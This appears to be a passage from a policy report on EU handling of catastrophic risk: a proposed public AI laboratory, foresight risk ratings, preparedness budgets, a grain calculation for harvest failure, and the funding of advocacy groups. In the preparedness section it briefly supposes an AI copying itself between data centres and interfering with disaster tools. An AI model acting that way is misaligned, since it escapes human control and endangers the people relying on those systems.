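The safety argument starts from the claim that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem. *Advanced AI*, a page by the Centre for Future Generations' team, says "we still don't know what 'safe AI' is". If so, a law can require companies to test their models but cannot make them use a method that nobody has invented. Companies have little reason to risk trying unproven methods while they are racing one another, and universities lack the computers to try them on large models. A public laboratory could take that risk and have the computers to run the tests.

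The laboratory's foundational research would include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and new designs with mathematical limits on what a model can do. It might also develop chips that record how they are used. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science* points out that such chips could help countries check compliance with an AI agreement. Checking compliance is a weak point in the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty.

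The argument is convincing for methods that researchers must test on very large models, but less so as a reason to train competitive models from scratch, because researchers can study models that companies have already published. Juijn and colleagues partly concede this, since they would have the laboratory work more on improving published models and less on building its own if published models kept up with the best private ones. They would still want it to train large models, because this would earn money and give researchers experience.

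The blueprint also reserves only a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for foundational research. With the full budget, that would be nearly €8 billion, a very large sum for AI safety, but the other three-quarters could go to larger models, applications and hardware. Governments would probably not pay even the €8 billion without the promise of economic growth. The laboratory's value for safety would therefore depend on whether its leaders protected foundational research from the commercial work used to justify the budget.

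### What the EU did instead

The Commission split the idea among several programmes, starting with computing power. The EU's InvestAI initiative set aside €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* describes this as following calls from the Centre and other organizations. The EU opened the call for bids in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

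The research council became RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The centre had asked for an independent institution with its own research teams and a large share of the gigafactories' computing time, but RAISE is so far much looser than that. A pilot call offers money for fundamental research on AI, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. In October 2026 the Commission added three online platforms and a scheme in which companies and foundations, including Nvidia and Google DeepMind, pledge models, computing time or training to scientists (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* had complained that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science, and the pledging scheme has the same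 focus.

The laboratory came from national governments. France, Germany and the Commission launched a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the laboratory was due to launch in March 2026. On 2 December 2026, seven countries, including France and Germany, announced a European Future AI Initiative in Paris, which the French presidency called "historic" in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The two initiatives are probably the same project, since their main backers and non-profit design match.

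The initiative plans to mobilize more than €1 billion in its first phase, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised about €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven countries are considering adding 100 million processor-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, compared with 400,000 processors in the 200,000 superchips of the centre's plan. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

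| The centre's proposal | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public control | A consortium of states will own the laboratory | Adopted |
| In-house teams and outside programmes in one institution | The laboratory will recruit researchers; RAISE supports scientists elsewhere | Partly adopted |
| Very large computing centres | A call for seven gigafactories, separate from the laboratory | Partly adopted |
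| Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders | Seven EU countries, with room for other states | Not adopted |
| €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion, partly in kind | Not adopted |
| Trustworthy AI as the main mission | First subjects include models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science | Not adopted so far |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. The laboratory's managers have not yet chosen its first programmes, so they could still add safety research. But MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* gave an earlier list of priorities for the Franco-German project, and all of them were ways to make AI more capable.

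The Centre for Future Generations says in its annual report that the January 2025 blueprint "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". But von der Leyen had made her promise six months earlier, and Juijn and colleagues themselves mention other experts' proposals, priced at €25 billion to €110 billion. The centre may have influenced the later design through its workshops and private briefings, but public ownership and non-profit status are such common choices that their adoption is weak evidence of its influence.

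### Objections to the plan

Even €35 billion might not be enough to reach the frontier. In its *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations says the cost of developing a leading model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a model cost €100 million in 2024, its successor in 2027 would cost about €4.3 billion. The centre argues that Europe should look for neglected methods instead of copying American ones, and that it could rent out its computers if the research failed.

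In January 2025 the centre also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a relatively poor newcomer could succeed. Later that year, it argued for concentrated resources in its submission on RAISE, saying that DeepSeek's progress had still required billion-dollar infrastructure. If both statements are true, they suggest that €35 billion could pay for a serious attempt at the frontier, but that the €1 billion for the Paris initiative is unlikely to.

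A public laboratory would also add another competitor to a race that Juijn and colleagues blame for careless product releases. The centre argues that a non-profit would feel less pressure to release models early and could set a standard for companies to follow. It is plausible that commercial pressure would be lower, but politicians on the board might want national advantage as much as shareholders want profit. Juijn and colleagues themselves appealed to that desire when they warned that this might be the EU's "last chance to catch up".

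The Centre for Future Generations shares a third worry, that the project could lack focus. According to a summary on its news page, a European CERN for AI could end up "being everything and nothing at once". Yet the examples in the centre's own blueprint range from power grids and laboratory robots to health data and new materials. The blueprint would limit programmes to work that serves the mission and that nobody else is likely to do. The second test is useful, but the first excludes little, because half the mission is to speed up "AI applications that enrich society".

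Existing programmes might already do some of this work. In early 2025 the centre had a good answer to this objection: each of the EU's smaller "AI factories" could spend at most €400 million on computing and had no research agenda of its own. The overlap has grown since. The Commission is running a competition to fund one frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026), and Germany's innovation agency has a €125 million contest for up to ten teams (*SPRIND Next Frontier AI*, 2026). The centre wants the gigafactories to supply computing power, RAISE to coordinate existing researchers and the new laboratory to do sensitive work. This division is sensible, but it leaves the laboratory dependent on computers that others control.

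### Biosecurity in the Biotech Act

Outside AI, the centre has lobbied on the European Biotech Act, a law meant to strengthen the EU's biotechnology industry. It met advisers to Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis and replied to the public consultation in late 2025. It asked for safeguards against misuse and for a law that treats biotechnology as a strategic matter, not only a health issue. In January 2025, a press report on calls for the EU to consider screening orders for synthetic DNA had mentioned the centre.

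The Centre for Future Generations says its advocacy helped turn biosecurity from a "peripheral concern" into a recognized priority of the Act. It names no provision that resulted from its submission, so its account establishes only access, the first step of the four-step test. In July 2026 it said it would keep pressing for the safeguards in its submission and for the broader approach, which suggests it had not yet secured everything it wanted. Like Pour Demain, it would share the credit for any success with its partners.

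### The AI team becomes Arq

In 2026 the centre's board moved its advanced AI work into a new foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel, who had directed the programme. The centre's announcement, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, gives two reasons: preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) had become a mainstream concern in the EU institutions, and the field was moving so fast that it needed its own organization. Money may also have been a reason, though the announcement does not mention it. The centre spent €1.7 million more than its income in 2025, a gap it had planned to cover from reserves.

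Arq is financially and operationally independent, and plans to extend the work to how well institutions and societies can cope with advanced AI. The centre keeps its programmes on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. It will also continue to work on AI, focusing on how much autonomy AI systems should have in areas such as welfare claims and military targeting. Arq therefore takes over most of the advocacy for a CERN for AI, as the new European laboratory prepares to choose its leaders and first research programmes.

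## Catastrophic risk in EU foresight and preparedness policy

Strategic foresight and preparedness are two existing EU policies that could cover human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Preparedness is what governments do in advance to prevent, withstand and recover from a crisis. EU foresight staff have already rated risks on a scale that Nick Bostrom devised for existential risk. But preparedness has most of the money, and its planners mostly have in mind disasters that leave part of Europe able to help the rest.

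### From a weak signal to a law

EU foresight starts with more than 150 "scanners", who since 2021 have sent early signs of change to the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network through which the EU institutions share work on long-term trends. In workshops, experts group related signs into "weak signals", and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, checks how plausible they are. The Commission also published a Strategic Foresight Report every year from 2020 to 2023 and again in 2025. The first was meant to start a process that would inform major initiatives and help the Commission design "future-proof" laws, according to EU Reporter's *Commission unveils its first Strategic Foresight Report*.

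Suppose several scanners notice cheap machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA without going through the screening applied to DNA orders. Participants in a workshop turn their notes into a weak signal, and the Centre investigates it. Officials preparing a biotechnology law can then use the finding in their impact assessment, the study in which the Commission compares its options before proposing a major law. If they think the danger is serious enough, they can add an article on it to the draft law, though Parliament and the Council can still delete it.

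No step in this process requires anyone to act on a weak signal. An official can ignore one without explaining why, and the public would rarely find out.

### Forty risks on Bostrom's scale

The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), a pilot study by five researchers, is probably the fullest EU treatment of existential risk in general. The researchers asked groups of disaster specialists to each choose one weak signal, gave each group a second at random, and had them imagine a future where both had come true. One pairing, legal rights for nature and products made from fungi, led to a fictional newspaper story about a fight between farmers and fungi.

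The groups then traced the consequences of each future, step by step, until they reached a risk or an opportunity. More than 60 participants produced over 350 of these chains of consequences. The researchers merged 135 mentions of risks into 40 distinct ones and sorted them into ten clusters, such as "lawless society" and "end of dominance of humans".

To rate the risks, the researchers ran a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own. Of the 92 participants, 68 answered every question. Almost half worked in the public sector, and 62% had dealt with risks for at least five years. Participants rated the scope of each risk on five levels, from one person to all or almost all generations, and its severity as imperceptible, endurable or crushing.

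A risk counted as globally catastrophic if its scope was at least global and its severity at least endurable. An existential risk had to affect all or almost all generations, and its severity had to be crushing. By these criteria, 29 of the 40 risks qualified as globally catastrophic and three as existential. The table shows the most common answers for six of the risks.

| Risk | Scope | Severity | Rating |
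|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental degradation | All or almost all generations (68%) | Crushing (80%) | Existential |
| Loss of power by humans | All or almost all generations (53%) | Crushing (50%) | Existential |
| Environmental disasters | Several generations (48%) | Crushing (79%) | Existential |
| Armed conflicts | Several generations (42%) | Crushing (71%) | Globally catastrophic |
| Interruption of food supply | Global (66%) | Crushing (59%) | Globally catastrophic |
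| Financial bubbles | Global (77%) | Endurable (82%) | Globally catastrophic |

The rating in the third row does not follow the study's own rule. Only 25% of participants thought environmental disasters would affect all or almost all generations, so the risk should have been rated globally catastrophic, like armed conflicts.

The method also takes the most common answer for scope and for severity separately. For loss of power by humans, 53% chose the widest scope and 50% the highest severity, but they may not be the same people. If everyone answered both questions, the share who chose both, and so considered the risk existential, could be anywhere from 3% to 50%. The result for environmental degradation is much firmer, because that share would be at least 48%.

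"Loss of power by humans" covers both the worry that AI might surpass human abilities and take over decisions and the very different worry that animals and ecosystems might gain legal rights that restrict how people live. The researchers even warn that protecting nature could reduce human power, so that reducing one existential risk would increase another. Few people worried about extinction would put legal rights for a river in the same category as an AI that nobody can switch off. Because the rating covers both worries, it is weak evidence of how seriously EU experts take loss of control over AI.

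The lower category is so broad that it includes cartel price-fixing and loss of privacy, which are nothing like the plagues and world wars Bostrom and Cirkovic had in mind. Because it contains nearly three-quarters of the listed risks, it is of little help to an official deciding which to prepare for first.

The researchers did not ask how likely each risk was, reasoning that very serious risks need preparation at any probability. That is a good reason to have some plan for each risk, but not a good basis for deciding how much to spend on it. They also did not ask when a crisis might happen, because crises can develop unexpectedly.

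The list of 40 risks does not include volcanic eruptions, solar storms or asteroids, probably because it began with a scan for signs of change, which will not pick up a danger that has been the same for thousands of years. The researchers checked their list against the literature and found no major gaps. Participants could also suggest missing risks, but the researchers counted only three of these as new: aliens, a shift in cultural values and the loss of cultural heritage.

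The study is still useful evidence of influence. Its scale comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, and its references include *The Era of Global Risk*, a book co-edited by the Cambridge researcher Clarissa Rios Rojas. This meets the second step of the four-step test, citation in an official document. It is a strong example because Bostrom's scale determined which risks rated worst. But the influence came from researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, and the Centre notes that the study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

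The Centre has since promoted the method more than the ratings. It hosted a panel on foresight and risk assessment at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, the Joint Research Centre reports, and offers instructions for running similar workshops.

### The 2025 report on resilience

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) is about "resilience 2.0", its term for anticipating shocks and changing in advance instead of only reacting to them. The Commission sets out a vision for 2040 of peace, democratic values and well-being. It sees the main long-term threats as insecurity since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the breakdown of international rules, and damage to the climate and nature. Extreme weather cost the EU €738 billion between 1980 and 2023, 22% of it from 2021 to 2023.

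In its list of global developments, the Commission comes closest to describing a worst case when it warns about climate tipping points, such as melting ice sheets and the disruption of Atlantic currents. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre advised the EU to include tipping points in its risk planning. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reports that at least five of 16 known tipping points could be crossed if average warming exceeds 1.5°C. Planning for tipping points would partly address the Global Challenges Foundation's complaint that nothing obliges governments to respond to the danger that the Atlantic currents will collapse.

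On technology, the Commission is mainly concerned with Europe's competitiveness and independence, though it acknowledges risks to manage. *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, CADE's summary of the report's digital parts, describes biotechnology and robotics as ways to strengthen Europe's ability to respond to long-term challenges.

The Commission has long defined resilience as the ability to "bounce forward" after a shock. The concept is much better suited to catastrophes that humanity could recover from than to extinction, which leaves no one to recover. A society that copes well with recoverable catastrophes is also less likely to collapse completely.

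The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, thought the report too cautious. Its opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, criticizes the analysis as too close to current political trends and asks for several very different scenarios for testing EU strategies. But the disruptions the committee lists include gaps in innovation and the cost of delaying EU enlargement, which are real problems but much less severe than the scenarios a group worried about extinction would want.

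The Commission described the 2025 edition as transitional and promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026. In September 2026 the Joint Research Centre published a study of the EU's disaster resilience up to 2040. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*, the study identifies 12 priority capabilities, including early warning, cyber resilience and cross-border cooperation, and keeping essential services running came first among them. The study also lists 12 useful technologies, from advanced sensors to digital models of whole cities.

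### From the Niinistö report to a new budget

EU preparedness policy took its present form after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ursula von der Leyen asked Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, for advice on it, and he delivered his report, *Safer Together*, in October 2024. He wanted the EU to adopt something like the Finnish system, in which ministries, companies, the armed forces and households all help prepare for crises. He also proposed that about a fifth of the EU budget serve security and crisis preparedness.

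The Commission turned many of his ideas into the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, which has 30 main actions. They include common exercises, minimum standards for essential services, and preparedness lessons in schools. The table shows the status of the main measures in late 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niinistö report (October 2024) | Advice | None | Basis for the strategy |
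| Preparedness Union Strategy (March 2025) | Policy paper, not binding | No separate budget | 30 main actions under way or planned |
| 72-hour guideline | Voluntary | Households buy their own supplies | Governments choose their own advice |
| EU-wide risk and threat assessment | Guides planning, not binding | Staff time | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Stockpiling and medical-countermeasures strategies (July 2025) | Policy papers, not binding | Existing EU and national programmes | Build on existing reserves |
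| New Civil Protection Mechanism (proposed July 2025) | Binding once adopted | €10.68 billion proposed for 2028–2034 | Parliament and the Council have negotiating positions |

Most of these measures are not laws. According to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (2026), by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), one in seven of the 423 initiatives the Commission had announced by September 2026 came under defence and security, a priority it pursues mainly without legislation. One reason is that the EU treaties let the EU support and coordinate national civil protection but not harmonize national laws on it, so the Commission cannot use its civil-protection powers to make every government store food.

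The best-known part of the strategy is its guideline that every household should be able to manage for 72 hours without outside help, with enough water, food, medicine and light. This frees rescuers to concentrate on people who cannot look after themselves. Three days of supplies would have been more than enough for the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where most people had power again within a day.

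The EU-wide risk and threat assessment is the most important measure for worst cases, because other planning is meant to be based on it. If it covers only dangers that seem likely within a few years, the resulting exercises and reserves will probably leave out rare catastrophes. According to the Commission's 2025 foresight report, the strategy at least recognizes the need to consider "even hard-to-imagine longer-term scenarios".

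The two strategies of July 2025 cover supplies. Under the stockpiling strategy, governments would share information about their reserves, and the EU would fill gaps in goods such as medicines, generators and shelters. The medical strategy deals with developing, making and buying vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. It covers viruses with pandemic potential, drug-resistant infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU has stronger legal powers on health, because a 2022 regulation requires governments to plan for serious cross-border health threats.

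The Civil Protection Mechanism is the EU's main tool for responding to disasters. A country that cannot cope asks for help, a centre in Brussels passes on the request, and other countries offer teams or equipment. In summer 2026, for example, a Czech helicopter fought wildfires near Bordeaux. Countries have used the mechanism more than 900 times, according to Centrum.cz's *Požáry, pandemie, válka. Unie chce být lépe připravená na všechny typy krizí*. The Council of the EU's *EU civil protection* (2026) lists epidemics and disasters caused by people among the emergencies it covers, as well as fires, floods and earthquakes. A shared reserve called rescEU provides extra help when national resources run out.

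The Commission wants to combine the mechanism with funding for health emergencies from 2028. On 12 November 2026, Parliament voted by 424 to 105, with 83 abstentions, to raise the seven-year budget from €10.68 billion to €12.42 billion. It wants 40% for civil protection, 40% for health and 20% in reserve, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*. The Council of the EU agreed a partial position eight days later, according to its *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). The sums depend on negotiations over the whole EU budget, for which the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion.

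Parliament's figure comes to just under €4 a year for each person in the EU. The Commission's figure is about 0.5% of its whole budget proposal, far below Niinistö's 20%, though his target also covered defence and other security spending. Some critics think the reform would give Brussels too much power, according to Centrum.cz.

### Which catastrophes the EU covers

The next table compares five scenarios with the main EU strategies and laws. National governments may have secret plans, especially for nuclear war, so "no public plan" does not mean that no plan exists.

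| Scenario | Explicit mention | Plan at continental or global scale | Money for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, as a deliberate biological threat | Yes, for pandemics of any origin | Yes, for vaccines, medicines and protective equipment |
| Nuclear war with global crop failure | Only in parts: war, radiation and food shortages | No public plan for the combination | For radiation and decontamination, but not for feeding Europe |
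| Very large volcanic eruption | Yes, mainly as a regional hazard | For air traffic, but no public plan for lost harvests | General disaster aid |
| Severe solar storm | Yes, in space and electricity policy | Partly, through electricity crisis plans | For monitoring and some emergency generators |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes, in the code for AI companies | Safety duties on companies, but no public plan for an AI that escapes control | For supervising companies, but not for an emergency response |

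Of the catastrophic risks, the EU is best prepared for an engineered pandemic, largely because of COVID-19. Hospitals need protective equipment and vaccines whether a virus is natural or engineered. An engineered virus could still be worse than the plans assume if it were designed to resist existing drugs or released in several cities at once.

A severe solar storm can send strong currents through long power lines and damage large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. With warnings from satellites, grid operators can reduce the load or switch off equipment. If the transformers were still damaged, generators could keep hospitals running, but the EU does not have nearly enough generators to power a city for months.

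For AI, prevention is well ahead of response. The largest companies have to assess the risk of losing control of their models, but a disaster official who learned that a model was copying itself between data centres would have no special procedure to follow. She could treat it as a cyberattack, which would probably help at first, but cyberattack plans usually assume human attackers, whom police can arrest and governments can deter.

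A nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption could send smoke or sulphur high into the atmosphere, which would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests, possibly for several years. EU planners know about each part of this problem. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's 2024 survey warned that a long interruption of food supplies could lead to famine, civil wars and the collapse of governments, but they considered a short one endurable. EU policy seems to make the same distinction and to prepare mainly for short interruptions.

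### Three days of supplies and three years of bad harvests

A rough calculation compares the EU's grain supplies with what its people would need in a long harvest failure. If each of the EU's 450 million people needs 2,100 kilocalories a day, and a kilogram of grain provides 3,400, each person needs about 0.62 kg of grain a day. For the whole EU, that is about 278,000 tonnes a day, or 101 million tonnes a year. In a normal year, the EU grows roughly 270 million tonnes of cereals and has around 40 million tonnes left in store before the next harvest.

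If every household followed the 72-hour guideline, homes in the EU would hold enough food for three days of a three-year crisis. These supplies would still help in the first week, when panic buying might empty the shops. The EU's stored grain would last almost five months if people ate nothing else and none of it was exported or fed to animals. But companies own most of that grain, and the EU requires governments to keep emergency stocks of oil but not of food. Finland is unusual in storing several months' worth of grain.

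Even if harvests fell by half for three years, the EU would grow about 135 million tonnes a year, more than the 101 million its people need. But farm animals normally eat around 160 million tonnes a year, so governments would have to decide quickly which herds to slaughter and how to ration what was left. Each month that animals ate as usual would use about 13 million tonnes, enough to feed the population for nearly seven weeks. Deciding one month earlier would save about 16 times as much food as households would store under the 72-hour guideline.

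If harvests fell by 80%, the EU would grow only 54 million tonnes a year. Stored grain would make up the difference for about ten months. After that, the harvest would supply barely half of what people need, and Europe would depend on fishing, the remaining animals and unusual sources such as seaweed or sugar made from wood. Imports would be unlikely to fill the gap because other countries would have lost their harvests too and would probably ban exports.

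How far harvests would fall is uncertain. Scientists who model nuclear war estimate losses of less than 10% of the world's crop calories after a small regional war and up to about 90% after an all-out war between Russia and the United States. The higher figures depend on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, which is disputed. The calculation also leaves out seed grain, spoilage, and damage to farms and transport, which would reduce the food available, though potatoes, sugar, vegetable oil and slaughtered livestock would add to it.

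### One plan for everything, or special plans for the worst?

Most disaster planners prefer an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for the effects that many disasters share. People need water, power, medical care and reliable information after an earthquake, a cyberattack or a war, and nobody can predict which will come next. The Joint Research Centre's 2026 study supports this approach and recommends planning by capability rather than by individual hazard. General capabilities are also easier to maintain, because rescuers who fight fires every summer get regular practice, while equipment for one rare catastrophe may sit in a warehouse until it no longer works.

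This argument is convincing for pandemics and fairly convincing for solar storms. It is weaker when a disaster affects everyone at once, because the Civil Protection Mechanism depends on some countries being able to spare what others need. If harvests failed across the continent, the Czech Republic would have no surplus grain to send to France. The shared reserve helps a little, but the EU could not buy food for 450 million people on the budgets now under discussion. At an illustrative €250 a tonne, a year's grain would cost about €25 billion, more than twice what the new mechanism would get over seven years.

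Some catastrophes also require decisions that a government would not prepare for by planning for ordinary disasters. In a food crisis, it would need to know who can decide to stop feeding animals and whether that person can compel farmers to obey. If the climate cooled, it would need to know which crops would grow and who has the seed. If an AI might be spreading through a data centre that hospitals use, it would need to decide when to shut the centre down. General planning can even make an AI emergency harder to handle, because the Joint Research Centre recommends AI-enabled tools for disaster response, and an AI that had escaped control might interfere with them.

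Critics of special plans can reasonably object that planning in detail for every imaginable catastrophe would waste years of ministries' time on documents nobody reads, and that small countries in particular have few planners. The objection is much weaker against a short list of catastrophes whose response would require something existing plans lack. Harvest failure and loss of control over AI clearly qualify. A solar storm qualifies mainly because of transformers, and an engineered pandemic needs little more than additions to existing pandemic plans.

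Such plans could also be cheap. A small team could work out within a year who would ration grain and under what law, and governments could test the plan in one of the exercises the Preparedness Union Strategy already calls for. Storing enough food for a long famine would cost far more and is harder to justify because nobody knows how likely such a famine is.

### A commissioner for intergenerational fairness

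Von der Leyen's second Commission includes the EU's first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef from Malta. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport, and he presented the 2025 foresight report, according to Table.Media's *Strategic Forsight* (2025). Having one person present foresight and speak for future generations could be useful because it gives someone in the Commission a reason to ask how its plans would affect people in 2100.

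The Commission promised a strategy on intergenerational fairness for 2026 and first convened a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens to discuss it. Like the preparedness strategy, the fairness strategy would not bind any government. Its value for reducing catastrophic risk depends largely on which generations it covers.

Fairness between people alive today mostly concerns pensions, housing, public debt and jobs. Young voters can press for these themselves, and the Commission's vision for 2040 already includes affordable housing and good conditions for starting a family. A strategy designed to also protect people not yet born, who cannot press for their own interests, might require every impact assessment to cover whether a law makes an irreversible catastrophe more or less likely. This would fit the existing procedure and cost little. It would also avoid most disputes in population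 ethics, because such catastrophes would usually harm people already alive.

Public records show little about what existential-risk groups contributed to these policies. The Commission's list of sources for its 2025 foresight report includes a public call for evidence and consultations with think tanks, but does not name the think tanks. The best-documented submissions are Pour Demain's joint reply on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and the Centre for Future Generations' reply on the Biotech Act, which both concern related policies.

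Both submissions deal largely with biological threats, where EU preparedness is already strongest. This choice still makes sense, because the EU's reserves of vaccines and masks help only after an outbreak has begun, while safeguards on biotechnology might prevent one. Food is the larger gap in the EU's response plans. The research group ALLFED has studied the questions a European plan would have to answer, such as which foods people could produce with little sunlight.

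## Who pays for the newer groups

The five groups founded since 2021 depend on donations. None has an endowment like the one Szombatfalvy gave the Global Challenges Foundation, or steady research grants like those of the Institute for Futures Studies. Much of the money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American grantmaking programme. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main donor to Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund from his cryptocurrency business until the business collapsed in November 2022.

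| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | Long-Term Future Fund | 2021 | $34,064 | First summer programme |
| Simon Institute | FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $820,000 | Not stated |
| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | $381,000 | General support |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | $44,000 | General support |
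| Simon Institute | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $1,461,194 over two years | General support, filed under AI risk |
| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $364,000 | General support |
| Pour Demain | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $70,000 | General support |
| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Centre for Future Generations | All donors together | 2025 | €5.58 million | Total income, 77% of that year's spending |
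| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $143,000, plus up to $138,000 in matching funds | General support |

The FTX figure comes from the July 2022 version of the EA Forum's profile of the Simon Institute. The institute's grants in the table total about $3.6 million, excluding matching funds. Open Philanthropy supplied 41% of that, Tallinn 36% and FTX 23%. These percentages cover only the listed grants, not the institute's whole budget, but they show how much it has relied on three donors.

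The Centre for Future Generations, which is far larger than the others, says two foundations supplied its first money. Its chief executive thanks the co-founders for their "vision and generosity". One co-founder, the chairman Steven Schuurman, made his fortune with the software company Elastic. The centre takes nothing from political parties and no "primary funding" from governments or companies, which leaves room for smaller sums. A British government research agency pays for its project on reflecting sunlight.

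The Existential Risk Observatory was self-funded at first and has remained short of money. In November 2024 Barten wrote that it had enough for about five months. He priced two articles in leading media and ten smaller ones at $35,000, an event at $20,000 and a policy paper at $18,000. All three would cost $73,000, well above the 2022 grant in the table. He also named the Long-Term Future Fund and the Centre for Future Generations (under its earlier name) as past funders, so one of the seven organizations has funded another. A group with five months' money has good reason to prefer work that produces visible results quickly over a treaty campaign that takes years.

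Tallinn also gives money indirectly, through other funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to CHERI, but it lists $2.1 million from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, the year that fund paid for CHERI's first summer.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Tallinn relies on a panel of "recommenders" to help assess applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the donors agree on the panel, whose members read the applications and meet several times. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. The donor similarly estimates how far to trust each recommender with more money. Software then simulates how the recommenders would allocate the money, the recommenders debate the results and revise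 their estimates, and the donor makes the final decision.

Suppose three recommenders each have $30,000 to allocate and a different favourite group. Each scores the first dollar to her favourite at 10, and the score falls by one point for every $10,000 it receives. She scores the other two favourites at zero and a fourth group at 6. Each recommender gives everything to her favourite because even the last dollar there scores 7, so the fourth group gets nothing even though it is the only one that all three score above zero.

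In 2024 the fund partly remedied this by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's scores. In the example, the favourites average at most 3.3, while the fourth group starts at 6 and still scores 4 after receiving $20,000, so if the simulated recommender has $20,000 to spend, all of it goes to the fourth group.

Pour Demain's grant followed this pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that all three panels gave it zero and the whole $70,000 came from the simulated average. The Simon Institute got $344,000 of its $364,000 from the main panel that year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that all of the institute's $400,000 came from the main panel in 2025. At least one recommender was probably enthusiastic about the Simon Institute, while Pour Demain had wider but milder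 support.

The design helps unusual projects, which a committee seeking consensus would reject. It also makes a large grant poor evidence that experts agree, and the fund warns that its grants do not represent the panel's average opinion.

The recommenders are often close to the groups they judge, and in 2025 people who already worked on AI risk had a large part in deciding who else would be funded to do so. Two members of that year's main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group for which the same round recommended $1.6 million, but another panel accounted for all but $46,000 of that sum.

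In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, in which the fund expected to distribute $63.6 million, up from $34.9 million the year before. The Simon Institute's guaranteed grant nevertheless fell by 64%. The rest of its award depends on raising money elsewhere, under a matching scheme that the fund introduced partly to make grantees more independent. The scheme gives grantees a reason to find other donors, but a small institute that finds none also goes without the matching money.

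### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Organizations that had hired people in expectation of promised grants had to find other funding for their salaries.

Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Under American law, the administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim some payments from the two years before the filing, including gifts it made while insolvent. A charity may have to repay such a gift even if it knew nothing of any fraud, because it gave the donor nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several leading effective altruist organizations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

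The Simon Institute's $820,000 grant was more than five times the cost of its first year. According to the EA Forum, the institute received the money four months before the bankruptcy, well inside the two-year period. If the institute had already spent it, repayment would have cost about twice what Tallinn gave in 2025. A prudent grantee in that position would freeze what was left and look for new donors.

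The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the institute in 2023, the year it narrowed its work to AI. In 2024 the institute won support from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, replacing one large technology donor with another.

### Do a few fortunes decide which risks officials hear about?

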